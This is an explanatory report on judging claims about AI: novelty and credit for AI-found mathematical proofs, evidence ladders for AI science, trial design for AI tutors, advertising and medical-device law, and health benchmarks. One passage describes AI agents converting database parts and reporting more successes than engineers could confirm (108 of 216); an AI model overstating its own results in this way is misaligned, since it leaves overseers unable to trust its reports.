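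| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, November | 17.4 million lines of Lean | Lean | Confirm the formal statement, work out the ideas |

A summit of 32 mathematicians in October recommended using formal proof to supplement existing practice and having subject experts guide the formal libraries (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)). Later proofs rely on the definitions in those libraries, so a wrong definition could affect many results at once.

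### Is it new?

Proof checkers can't detect whether someone has already proved a theorem. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom's website on these problems listed them as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

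Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and OpenAI could fairly have announced that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature. Sellke and Sawhney, who had run that search, sent the unit distance proof to outside experts seven months later, before OpenAI announced it. Bloom was one of the nine authors of the companion paper.

The public wiki on AI contributions to Erdős problems, which Tao helps to maintain, now separates solutions with no known precedent from those for which someone later found an earlier solution. An entry can therefore change category as people search further, which is sensible because nobody can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist. A model may also reproduce an obscure solution from its training data without citing it, much as models reproduced the official fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Its developer might then believe in good faith that the proof was new.

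A new proof usually combines old ideas with new ones, so a good novelty check identifies which parts are new. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of the unit distance disproof to earlier work. Erdős's own construction used a square grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger and larger number systems. Mathematicians had already used such systems in coding theory and sphere packing, and had already counted suitable numbers in one fixed system. The new part was letting the system grow without limit in this problem.

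Checking for novelty becomes much harder when results arrive in bulk. OpenAI released 372 results on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. Her first impression was that the paper was almost unreadable without AI help and its citations were "often irrelevant and confusing". Some of the results came with Lean certificates, which can show that a badly written proof is correct but not which of its ideas came from earlier papers.

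Sometimes an earlier result is too recent to be in any library. Eleven minutes after Aaronson posted about the Riemann hypothesis, a reader, Noah Snyder, linked to an announcement that a human, Alessandro Masullo, might have proved the generalized version months earlier, in about 2% as many pages as Anthropic's models used. If Masullo's proof is right, the models were not the first, but that does not make their proof any less correct.

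### How much did the model do?

Anyone can check a published proof, whoever found it. Checking the model's share of the work is harder because it requires records that the developer holds. The models behind the unit distance result, the 372 results and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof were all unavailable to the public at the time, so outsiders couldn't test them on the same problems.

The unit distance disproof is a good example of a result with almost no human input. OpenAI reports that it gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems and no special software for searching through proof strategies. The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people improved the presentation using Codex. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation.

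According to Radar Digital, a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, which dates from the 1980s, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The agents used an internal version of Gemini 4, and DeepMind announced the result on December 2. A computer checked the main theorems, so Pagano's role is no reason to doubt them, but it does matter when judging whether the agents could do such work alone. Both this proof and the unit distance disproof could be described as "AI proved it", but only the disproof supports a claim that a model can solve a famous problem on its own.

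A few words from an expert can also save a great deal of work. Gowers, writing in the companion paper, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it:

difficulty ≈ 2ᵏ + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits, and t is the time the expert then needs. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible hint sequences. For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines hints such as "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". The first hint chooses between two options, so it is nominally one bit, but Gowers would count it as more because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. To someone who gave a counterexample a 5% chance, it would be worth about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20).

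Gowers calls his estimates wild speculation, and he was thinking about the difficulty of proofs rather than credit for them. But his measure shows why developers should publish the prompts. If Pagano had told the agents which of 20 plausible approaches to pursue, that one sentence could have eliminated 95% of their search.

The software around the model also deserves some of the credit. Blanc and colleagues attribute the Aaronson–Ambainis proof to David Turturean, who used his company's research system with a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson says he doesn't know what role the system played compared with the model. Testing the model without the system would help settle this, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

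OpenAI disclosed more than usual about its 372 results. It said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company also published statistics on how many problems it had attempted, which let readers compare successes with failures, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The summaries cover less than 3% of the results, so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of the prompts.

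OpenAI had consulted AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians who work without pay and independently of any AI company, about the release. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group's recommendations, draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group notes that anyone who publishes a mathematics paper is expected to understand the argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it, but a person can now publish an AI's proof without being able to do any of these. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies stopped, outsiders could run the same prompts to check how much of the work the model did.

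Similar results from competitors are useful evidence in the meantime. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic's came first and has a slightly stronger bound, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Because both companies succeeded, the achievement is unlikely to have been a fluke of one company's setup, but this doesn't show that either model worked without help.

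### Tests on problems without published answers

Two projects choose the problems beforehand, so that a model's failures count as well.

In February, a group of mathematicians ran the first round of First Proof. They posted ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published, and released the encrypted answers about a week later. OpenAI initially thought six of its model's ten answers were probably right, but later concluded that one of the six was wrong. Checking the proof in Lean would have caught the mistake earlier, if someone had formalized the question correctly.

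Each contributor to FrontierMath: Open Problems supplies an unsolved problem and a program that can verify a solution, as Greg Burnham explained on Epoch AI's podcast. No answers exist to leak, so it matters much less who paid for the benchmark than it did with the original FrontierMath. Suitable problems are hard to find. The Jacobian conjecture would have been ideal, because a program can instantly check a proposed counterexample. A program can't easily check a long proof in prose, so a good score would mainly show that a model can find formulas and other objects with the required properties. Burnham describes the constraints on the problems as somewhat unnatural.

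### Does it matter?

Bloom asks whether mathematicians have learned something new about the problem from a proof. For the unit distance disproof, his answer is "a moderated yes". The disproof showed that deep number theory has more uses in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Several experts OpenAI consulted thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine it finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

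A result can also be important to mathematicians without being practically useful. In the companion paper's simplified proof, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor reaches two only when the number of points is about 2 to the power 10³⁷, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This doesn't weaken the disproof, because the conjecture was about growth without limit. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised the exponent to 1.014.

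One of OpenAI's 372 results is a method for multiplying whole numbers that beats a barrier from the 1960s. It reduces the running time from n log n to about n (log n)^0.9999999999999, where n is the number of digits. For numbers with a billion billion digits, this saves less than one part in a trillion, and any extra overhead would wipe out the gain. A theorist could reasonably call the method a breakthrough even though a company that sells computers has no use for it.

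People also exaggerate the practical consequences of a result. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out large quantum speedups only for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, where most experts hadn't expected any. It doesn't affect the quantum methods for factoring numbers or simulating chemistry.

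### Sciences without proofs

TheoPhysEval tests whether a model can do calculations in theoretical physics correctly, which doesn't guarantee that it is right about the world. Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research problems, each with a definite answer, and it got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 89% to nearly 100%.

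Several of Astra's answers were first marked wrong because they differed from human solutions that turned out to contain errors. Correcting those solutions was right, but rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the model and the human made the same mistake. Testers should also recheck a sample of the matching answers. The score covers only final answers, so the reasoning behind some of them could be flawed. People had also already chosen the questions and made them precise, which is a large part of research.

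Checking laboratory claims requires examining the physical evidence. A-Lab, an AI-guided robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was credited with discovering 43 new materials. It identified its products from how they scattered X-rays, partly with automated analysis. Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalyzed the data and argued in 2024 that the laboratory had made no new materials. In their view, many of these compounds were known ones whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. More and less regular arrangements of the same atoms can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

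The chemists checked the interpretation of A-Lab's data by reanalyzing it. In a full replication, a second laboratory would make the compounds from the same recipes and identify them independently. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, takes account of a later correction and concludes that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to make and analyze chosen compounds. Establishing whether any of them are new requires identifying them correctly, searching databases of known materials and getting an independent review.

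Li's paper also contains a "claim ladder", which matches scientific claims to the evidence they require:

| Level | What one may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI proposed a possible mechanism or candidate | Consistent with the literature, plausible |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests with baselines and checks for leaked data |
| L2 | An experiment supports it in this particular system | Controlled experiment, statistics |
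| L3 | Independent work supports it | Another laboratory, patient group or dataset |
| L4 | The causal mechanism holds up | Interventions, negative controls |
| L5 | The finding holds generally, within stated limits | Replication under several conditions |
| L6 | It can support a drug, material or engineering use | Safety, effectiveness, outside validation |

One of Li's examples is Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose and criticize hypotheses. It suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Experts helped choose which drugs to test, and some of those acted against the cancer in certain cell lines (cells grown in a laboratory). These results are L2 evidence, which is stronger than a plausible idea. The claim that Co-Scientist discovered a treatment for leukemia would be at L6.

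The cell experiment can show that a drug acts against leukemia at a given concentration. Studies in people are needed to find out whether patients would tolerate that concentration, whether enough of the drug would reach the bone marrow, and whether patients would live longer. Repeating the experiment in more dishes would make the L2 claim more secure but would not answer these questions.

Research doesn't always reach the levels in order. A good clinical trial can support a claim about treatment (L6) without establishing the mechanism (L4). Doctors prescribed aspirin, for instance, for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Li presents the levels as a template that each field must adapt, and notes that in mathematics a formal proof can be enough without any experiments. The ladder is most useful for spotting claims that were raised several levels between the experiment and the announcement.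 Li places most current evidence from AI science at around L1 to L3, and warns that public descriptions tend to drift toward L4 to L6. This can happen even when every sentence is accurate, for example if a careful article about cell lines appears under a photograph of a recovering patient.

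## What evidence a claim of benefit needs

A model that answers test questions well may not benefit people. They have to use it, act on its output, and do better than they would have without it. Suppose an AI mathematics tutor explains problems correctly 95% of the time, 40% of students ask it when they are stuck, and half of those work through the explanation instead of copying the answer. The tutor then helps in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50). If a third of the students it helps would have managed anyway with a friend or a textbook, it makes a difference in only 12.7% of cases. Launch posts usually report only the tutor's accuracy. Raising that to 99% would increase the 12.7% only to 13.2%, while getting 60% of students to ask would increase it to 19%.

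### Four levels of evaluation

Abrol, Chia and colleagues divide evaluation into four levels in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. They wrote for organizations that use AI to improve health, schooling or farm incomes in poorer countries, but the levels suit any product meant to help people.

| Level | Question | Usual method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model | Does the AI behave as intended? | Compare its answers with ideal ones | Wrong or unsafe answers, or different answers to the same question |
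| 2: product | Do people use it as intended? | Usage records, quick experiments with the design | People try it once and leave |
| 3: user | Does it change what users think, feel and do in the intended way? | Surveys, interviews, analysis of conversations, quick experiments | Users like it but come to depend on it |
| 4: impact | Does it improve lives at a reasonable cost? | Randomized trial with outside researchers | Nothing improves, or something cheaper works as well |

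Suppose a company sells schools an AI tutor for fractions and claims that students learn more with it. At the first level, teachers write good replies to a few hundred typical student messages, and the company scores the tutor's replies against them. An overall score can hide important gaps. In an example from Abrol and colleagues, a helpline for pregnant women answers someone who is always hot and itchy. The reply gets 4 out of 5 for relevance, 5 for empathy and 3 for completeness, or 80% overall, so a kind tone makes up for missing medical advice. A tutor that encourages students but explains division badly could also get a good average, so the company should report accuracy separately.

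Anyone assessing a claim of benefit should also be wary of letting software judge its own success. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers using AI agents to convert parts of a database from one system to another. The engineers checked 216 converted parts against the original database and could confirm only 108 as correct, fewer than the system had reported. A second model, used as a judge, changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with its randomness set to zero.

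At the second level, the company looks at who uses the tutor. If it gives accounts to 1,000 students, it might find that 600 log in at least once and 150 still use it every week after two months. It can also show half of the new students shorter explanations and see whether more of them come back. Such experiments are cheap, and a tutor that students don't use is unlikely to improve their grades. But students may also come back every day because the tutor does their homework. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), from a research network that runs trials of social programs, warns that usage and technical data alone can't show whether people's lives improve.

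The third level is about how students study, including whether they understand the task, set themselves goals, try different strategies and learn from their mistakes. The company could compare its tutor with a simple program without AI that only assigns goal-setting exercises. It should also have students solve some problems with the tutor switched off, because those who rely on it may do well only while they have it, and a survey of their confidence would not show this.

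The fourth level concerns whether students learn more mathematics than they otherwise would have, and whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand this evidence too early, since a trial of an unreliable or unused product is a waste. Good results at the first three levels are a reason to run a trial, but they don't predict its outcome very well. Nearly all the benchmark scores in launch announcements are first-level evidence, and they are often weaker than the tutor's first-level evidence because they come from testing a model outside the product people will use.

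### How a trial isolates the effect

Students learn mathematics during a school year with or without a tutor, so a rise in their scores doesn't by itself show that the tutor helped. Suppose that students with the tutor go from 50 to 62 points on a test, while similar students without it go from 50 to 59. The tutor's effect is 3 points, not 12. The students without the tutor are the comparison group, and their gain estimates what the tutored students would have gained without it.

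Students who choose to practice fractions every week are probably more motivated than their classmates and would have done better anyway, so comparing the company's 150 weekly users with everyone else would not show whether the tutor helped. Randomization solves this by letting chance decide who gets the tutor. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. In schools it is often better to randomize whole classes, because students share accounts and teachers adjust their lessons to the tool.

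A claim of benefit also needs a description of the comparison group. Its students may have a textbook, a human tutor or, very often by now, a free chatbot. An AI tutor could easily help students more than a textbook does but no more than a free chatbot, and "students learn more" doesn't specify which comparison was made.

The outcome measure is what the trial counts as success. A test written by the company may resemble the tutor's exercises and so overstate the tutor's benefit, while a state exam is more neutral but might contain only three questions on fractions. Ideally neither the participants nor the researchers know who is in which group, which is called double blinding. Students will know whether they are using the tutor, but the people who mark the exams needn't know which group each student was in.

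Researchers usually convert the result into an effect size, so that they can compare trials that used different tests:

effect size = (average with the tutor − average without it) / standard deviation

If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 3-point gain is an effect size of 0.2, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In a selective school where scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same gain would be an effect size of 0.3.

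Small effects take large trials to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many students:

students per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

A trial needs 400 students in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and 1,600 to detect an effect of 0.1. Randomizing by class raises these numbers, because classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike. With 25 students per class and 15% of the variation in scores lying between classes, each group has to be 4.6 times as large (1 + 24 × 0.15). For an effect of 0.2, that is about 74 classes in each group.

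The analysis should include every student who was offered the tutor, even those who never logged in. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose the offer raises the average score by 0.03 standard deviations, and 15% of the students use the tutor regularly. If nobody else benefits, the regular users gained an average of 0.2 standard deviations (0.03 / 0.15). Both figures are correct, but a school paying for 1,000 licenses should use 0.03, because that is the average gain across all the students offered the tutor.

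Finally, researchers should preregister the trial by publishing their choice of main outcome and their planned analysis before they see any results. A useless tutor tested on 20 independent outcomes has a 64% chance of showing an effect that is statistically significant at the 5% level on at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). Without preregistration, the company could report only the significant results and omit the rest.

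### What advertising law demands

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1984), a company needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. Evidence found later doesn't undo the violation, although the agency may not sue over a claim that proved true. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim and the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering the evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

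The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets out what this means for different claims. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any objective claim | Competent and reliable evidence | "Sorts invoices with 98% accuracy" |
| Health benefit or safety | Scientific evidence that qualified people gathered and judged objectively, by methods their profession accepts | "Helps you sleep longer" |
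| Treatment of a serious disease | At least one randomized, well-controlled human trial, double-blind if feasible, with significant results on the disease or a validated stand-in for it | "Relieves arthritis" |
| "Clinically proven" | Enough to convince the relevant scientific community | "Clinically proven to reduce anxiety" |

FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance* defines "competent and reliable scientific evidence" in more detail. Experts in the relevant condition must have done the research objectively, using generally accepted methods, and it must hold up when considered with all other relevant evidence. For health benefits, this generally means randomized trials with results that are statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. Customer surveys are never enough. The seller of a brain-training program can't rely on a medical institution's advice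 to keep the mind active and has to test its own program. By the same reasoning, a trial of one AI health coach wouldn't support claims about another.

The guidance treats press releases, social media posts and interviews as advertising, and holds companies responsible for what their advertising implies. It also says that important qualifications should not be left to fine print or links. The guidance is written for health products, but its point about fine print fits model launches well, since developers often put the conditions of a test in notes below a table. The law covers only objective claims, however, so OpenAI's claim of "bringing real value to people every day" is probably too vague to need evidence.

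Workado advertised that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, a claim that was easy to test. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, about the same as a coin toss. The agency alleged that the model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, so this was a failure of external validity. If an editor checks 100 articles, ten of them written by AI, and the detector is right 53% of the time on both kinds, it will flag about five of the AI articles and 42 of the human ones. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged articles would then be human-written, compared with about one in six at the advertised 98%.

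The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. The company must also keep that evidence and tell eligible customers about the settlement. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects such evidence to include information about how a company trained and tested its model, but describes the standards for evidence of AI performance as still developing.

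States can also challenge companies' claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this rate was inaccurate and settled with the company in September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

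A rate that low is hard to establish. If the rate is per summary, a company would have to review about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The reviewers would also have to catch every error. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that an AI system first flagged summaries that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviewed the flagged ones. If the AI missed half of the severe errors, the physician would never see them and the measured rate would be half the true one.

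Pieces objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported its error rates and made no finding about safety, and that the industry had no common way to classify such errors, as Alder reports in The HIPAA Journal. The lack of a common classification is a fair point, but it is also a good reason for the remedy. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, a rule that would change many launch posts if it applied to them.

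This system mostly works after the fact, and parts of it are contested. Xlear, which sells a sinus product, sued to establish that the law doesn't require advertisers to substantiate claims in advance, or at least not with randomized trials. A federal judge in Utah dismissed the case as premature. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, expect the argument to return when the FTC next takes a company to court. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, a critical account from another law firm, notes that the agency has yet to base an enforcement action on its 2022 guidance. The general duty to have evidence is much older and more secure than the specific demand for trials.

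### When software becomes a medical device

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some functions in 2016, including administrative software, general wellness products and certain tools whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. A chatbot could therefore give the same advice about a rash as a regulated device and differ only in its maker's stated purpose. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, suspect that some companies call their mental health chatbots wellness products to avoid regulation.

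That regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has no settled policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the discussion paper and stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

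The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests a "competency" assessment modeled loosely on how physicians qualify. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. A model can pass the benchmark tests without a physician's years of practice, as with "graduate-level" scores on GPQA, so much will depend on how demanding the clinical stage is.

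Developers of general models could also file technical information for device makers to refer to. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The paper drew more than 500 comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part risk scheme but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

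FDA clearance doesn't prove that patients do better, either. It doesn't necessarily require improved clinical outcomes, according to a 2025 report in the medical journal JAMA that Tobey and colleagues quote. They also describe a study of roughly 1,000 cleared AI devices, which found that most of the devices later recalled by publicly traded companies had never been tested clinically.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to adopt, bases the evidence it expects for a digital health product on what the product does. Its standards have three tiers. Tier A covers software that saves staff time or money without directly affecting patients' health, Tier B covers products that inform people or help them track their health, and Tier C, which requires the strongest evidence, covers products that diagnose, treat or guide care.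 An appointment scheduler and a tool that suggests insulin doses might run on the same model, but NICE would expect far more evidence for the second. The framework is guidance for developers and buyers, and meeting it doesn't authorize a product for sale.

Two checklists help readers judge the studies. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials. Researchers should state which version of the AI they used, how they handled poor-quality inputs, what skill its users needed and what errors it made. A trial that doesn't name the version is almost useless once the product changes. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, is a similar checklist for studies that develop or test language models in health care. Both cover only reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy every item.

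### Standards for schools and for benchmarks

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, a US education law, defines four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 requires at least one well-run experiment that finds a significant positive effect on students. Tier 2 requires a study that compares similar groups without randomizing them. A correlation is enough for Tier 3 if the researchers adjust for differences between users and non-users. Tier 4 requires only a rationale based on research and some effort to study the effects.

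The fractions tutor could reach Tier 4 before anyone had measured whether students learned anything from it. It might reach Tier 3 if its 150 weekly users outscored their classmates after adjustment for earlier grades, though such adjustments can't fully remove differences in motivation. One good trial can qualify a product for Tier 1 even if many others found no effect, because under the Education Department's guidance only significant negative findings from other trials count against it. A school should therefore ask a vendor for the results of all its trials as well as the product's tier.

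The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the main American standards body for benchmarks. In December 2025 its AI center complained, according to Tobey and colleagues, that many evaluations don't make clear what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark to fit the purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary, and it improves evidence only at the first of the four levels, because even a perfectly run benchmark doesn't test a model with students.

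### Outside checks on safety but not on benefit

The newest rules for AI developers hardly address evidence of benefit. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Both measures are about whether a model is dangerous, and neither requires a developer to show that its model improves anyone's health, grades or work.

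Who checks a claim of benefit therefore depends on the product. The FDA may review the claim if the maker markets the product as a medical device, and a school district may ask for a tier of evidence if it is spending certain federal funds. Other claims fall under consumer law, which is usually applied only after a claim is public and someone has noticed a problem. A general statement that a model "helps doctors" or "makes teams more productive" can easily go unchecked.

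Letting buyers judge usefulness for themselves is not always enough. A useless health product can keep someone from getting a treatment that works, and hospitals and schools buy for patients and students who have little say in the choice.

### Are trials too slow?

Developers can object that trials are too slow for their products. A model may be sold for only ten weeks, so a trial that takes a school year would produce results for a model that nobody sells any more, and its successor may be much better. Demanding such evidence could keep useful tools from people or leave the market to companies that ignore the demand.

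The objection is strongest for claims about a particular model. But schools and hospitals buy products, which last longer than the models inside them. Researchers can randomly assign some students to use an AI tutor, with whatever updates the company makes, and record the version each student used. If new students enter the trial every term, researchers can compare each version's users with a control group from the same term. The trial then estimates the effect of the product as schools will use it, including the updates.

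Adaptive trials can save more time by letting researchers check the data along the way, drop versions that do badly and add new ones. Researchers have to fix the rules beforehand, because checking five times at the ordinary 5% threshold raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments used a similar design. It enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

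The RECOVERY trial was fast partly because its outcome was death within 28 days. Recruiting people is seldom the hard part of testing a popular AI product. Detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 people per group if they are randomized individually, and a trial of a widely used AI tutor might enroll them in a day. Waiting for the outcome takes much longer if it is measured over a school year, and no trial design can shorten that wait.

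Quicker tests can show whether an old result is likely to hold for a new version. The company would repeat the first two levels of evaluation with every update and the third with every larger update, and run a new trial when students start using the tutor differently. Relying on these quicker tests is risky because an improvement in one context may not carry over to another. Grynets and colleagues found that the same change of settings made one system 4.6 percentage points better at recognizing what users wanted, made a second 3.4 points worse and had no effect on a third. A stronger model could also be a worse tutor if its explanations are so complete that students stop working things out. The tests with the tutor switched off would be the most likely to detect this.

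Fast progress makes evidence of benefit harder to get, but a claim of benefit still needs it. A company that can't wait for a trial can advertise what it has measured, for instance that its tutor correctly explains 95% of a sample of fraction problems, without claiming that students learn more.

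## Trials and tests in health care

Developers usually base claims about a model's ability in health care on a benchmark score or a comparison with doctors, which shows how well the model performs but not how it affects patients. Researchers have also tested chatbots with members of the public and deployed an AI assistant in working clinics in Kenya.

### OpenAI's health benchmarks

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a rival Chinese benchmark, models wrote most of the conversations and 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which list what a good answer should or shouldn't do. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, grades answers against these criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that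 GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

As with the helpline for pregnant women, points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another, so an answer about chest pain could score well without telling the person to call an ambulance. Averages also hide how much a model's answers vary. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average score within a year, but that scores drop by a third when only the worst of several answers to each question counts.

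OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored doctors on HealthBench. The benchmark grades completeness as one of five qualities, so a doctor who writes three correct sentences would score lower on it than a model that writes three paragraphs.

HealthBench Professional, the newer version, corrects for length and uses questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that physicians in 50 countries had with a chatbot. Some of the tasks are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. OpenAI chose the tasks for how informative they were, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that a model handles 60% of a doctor's ordinary questions. *MDIA* also warns that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it writes the benchmark.

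Scores on HealthBench Professional are hard to compare. LLM Reference, a site that tracks scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* has Claude Fable 5 in first place with 66.0, but OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists the newer Fable 5.1 at 58.1. LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's scores aren't comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than a decline in the model's performance.

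On November 16, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, OpenAI announced "stronger clinical answers" for its product for hospitals and clinics. The headline of Pennic (2026), a trade report in *HLTH26* on the launch, mentions "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks". The mix of cases in a test affects how reassuring such a figure is. If 2% of the cases are emergencies, a model can get half of them wrong and still score 99%.

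### Microsoft's comparison with doctors

In October, Microsoft said that a new diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). In 2025, Microsoft researchers had reported that an earlier system was four times as accurate as doctors.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The test-taker sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers, including plausible made-up results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published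 one.

Microsoft's system has one model play five doctors, who debate what to do next. One keeps a list of likely diseases, for instance, while another argues against the leading diagnosis. Running on OpenAI's o3, the system diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% in its most expensive form. Twenty-one American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years of experience, correctly diagnosed an average of 19.9% of the 56 most recent cases.

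The 21 doctors, all generalists, could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information. Microsoft's rule was reasonable because the cases are online and a doctor could have looked up the answers. But in ordinary practice, a doctor with a puzzling case would read, ask colleagues and usually refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors in the study had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent under 12 minutes on each.

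Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3, which scored 78.6% with a simple prompt. In its standard form, Microsoft's system raised that to 81.9% and cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case, so its main contribution was to lower testing costs. Memorization probably doesn't explain the scores, since the system did about as well on the newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended.

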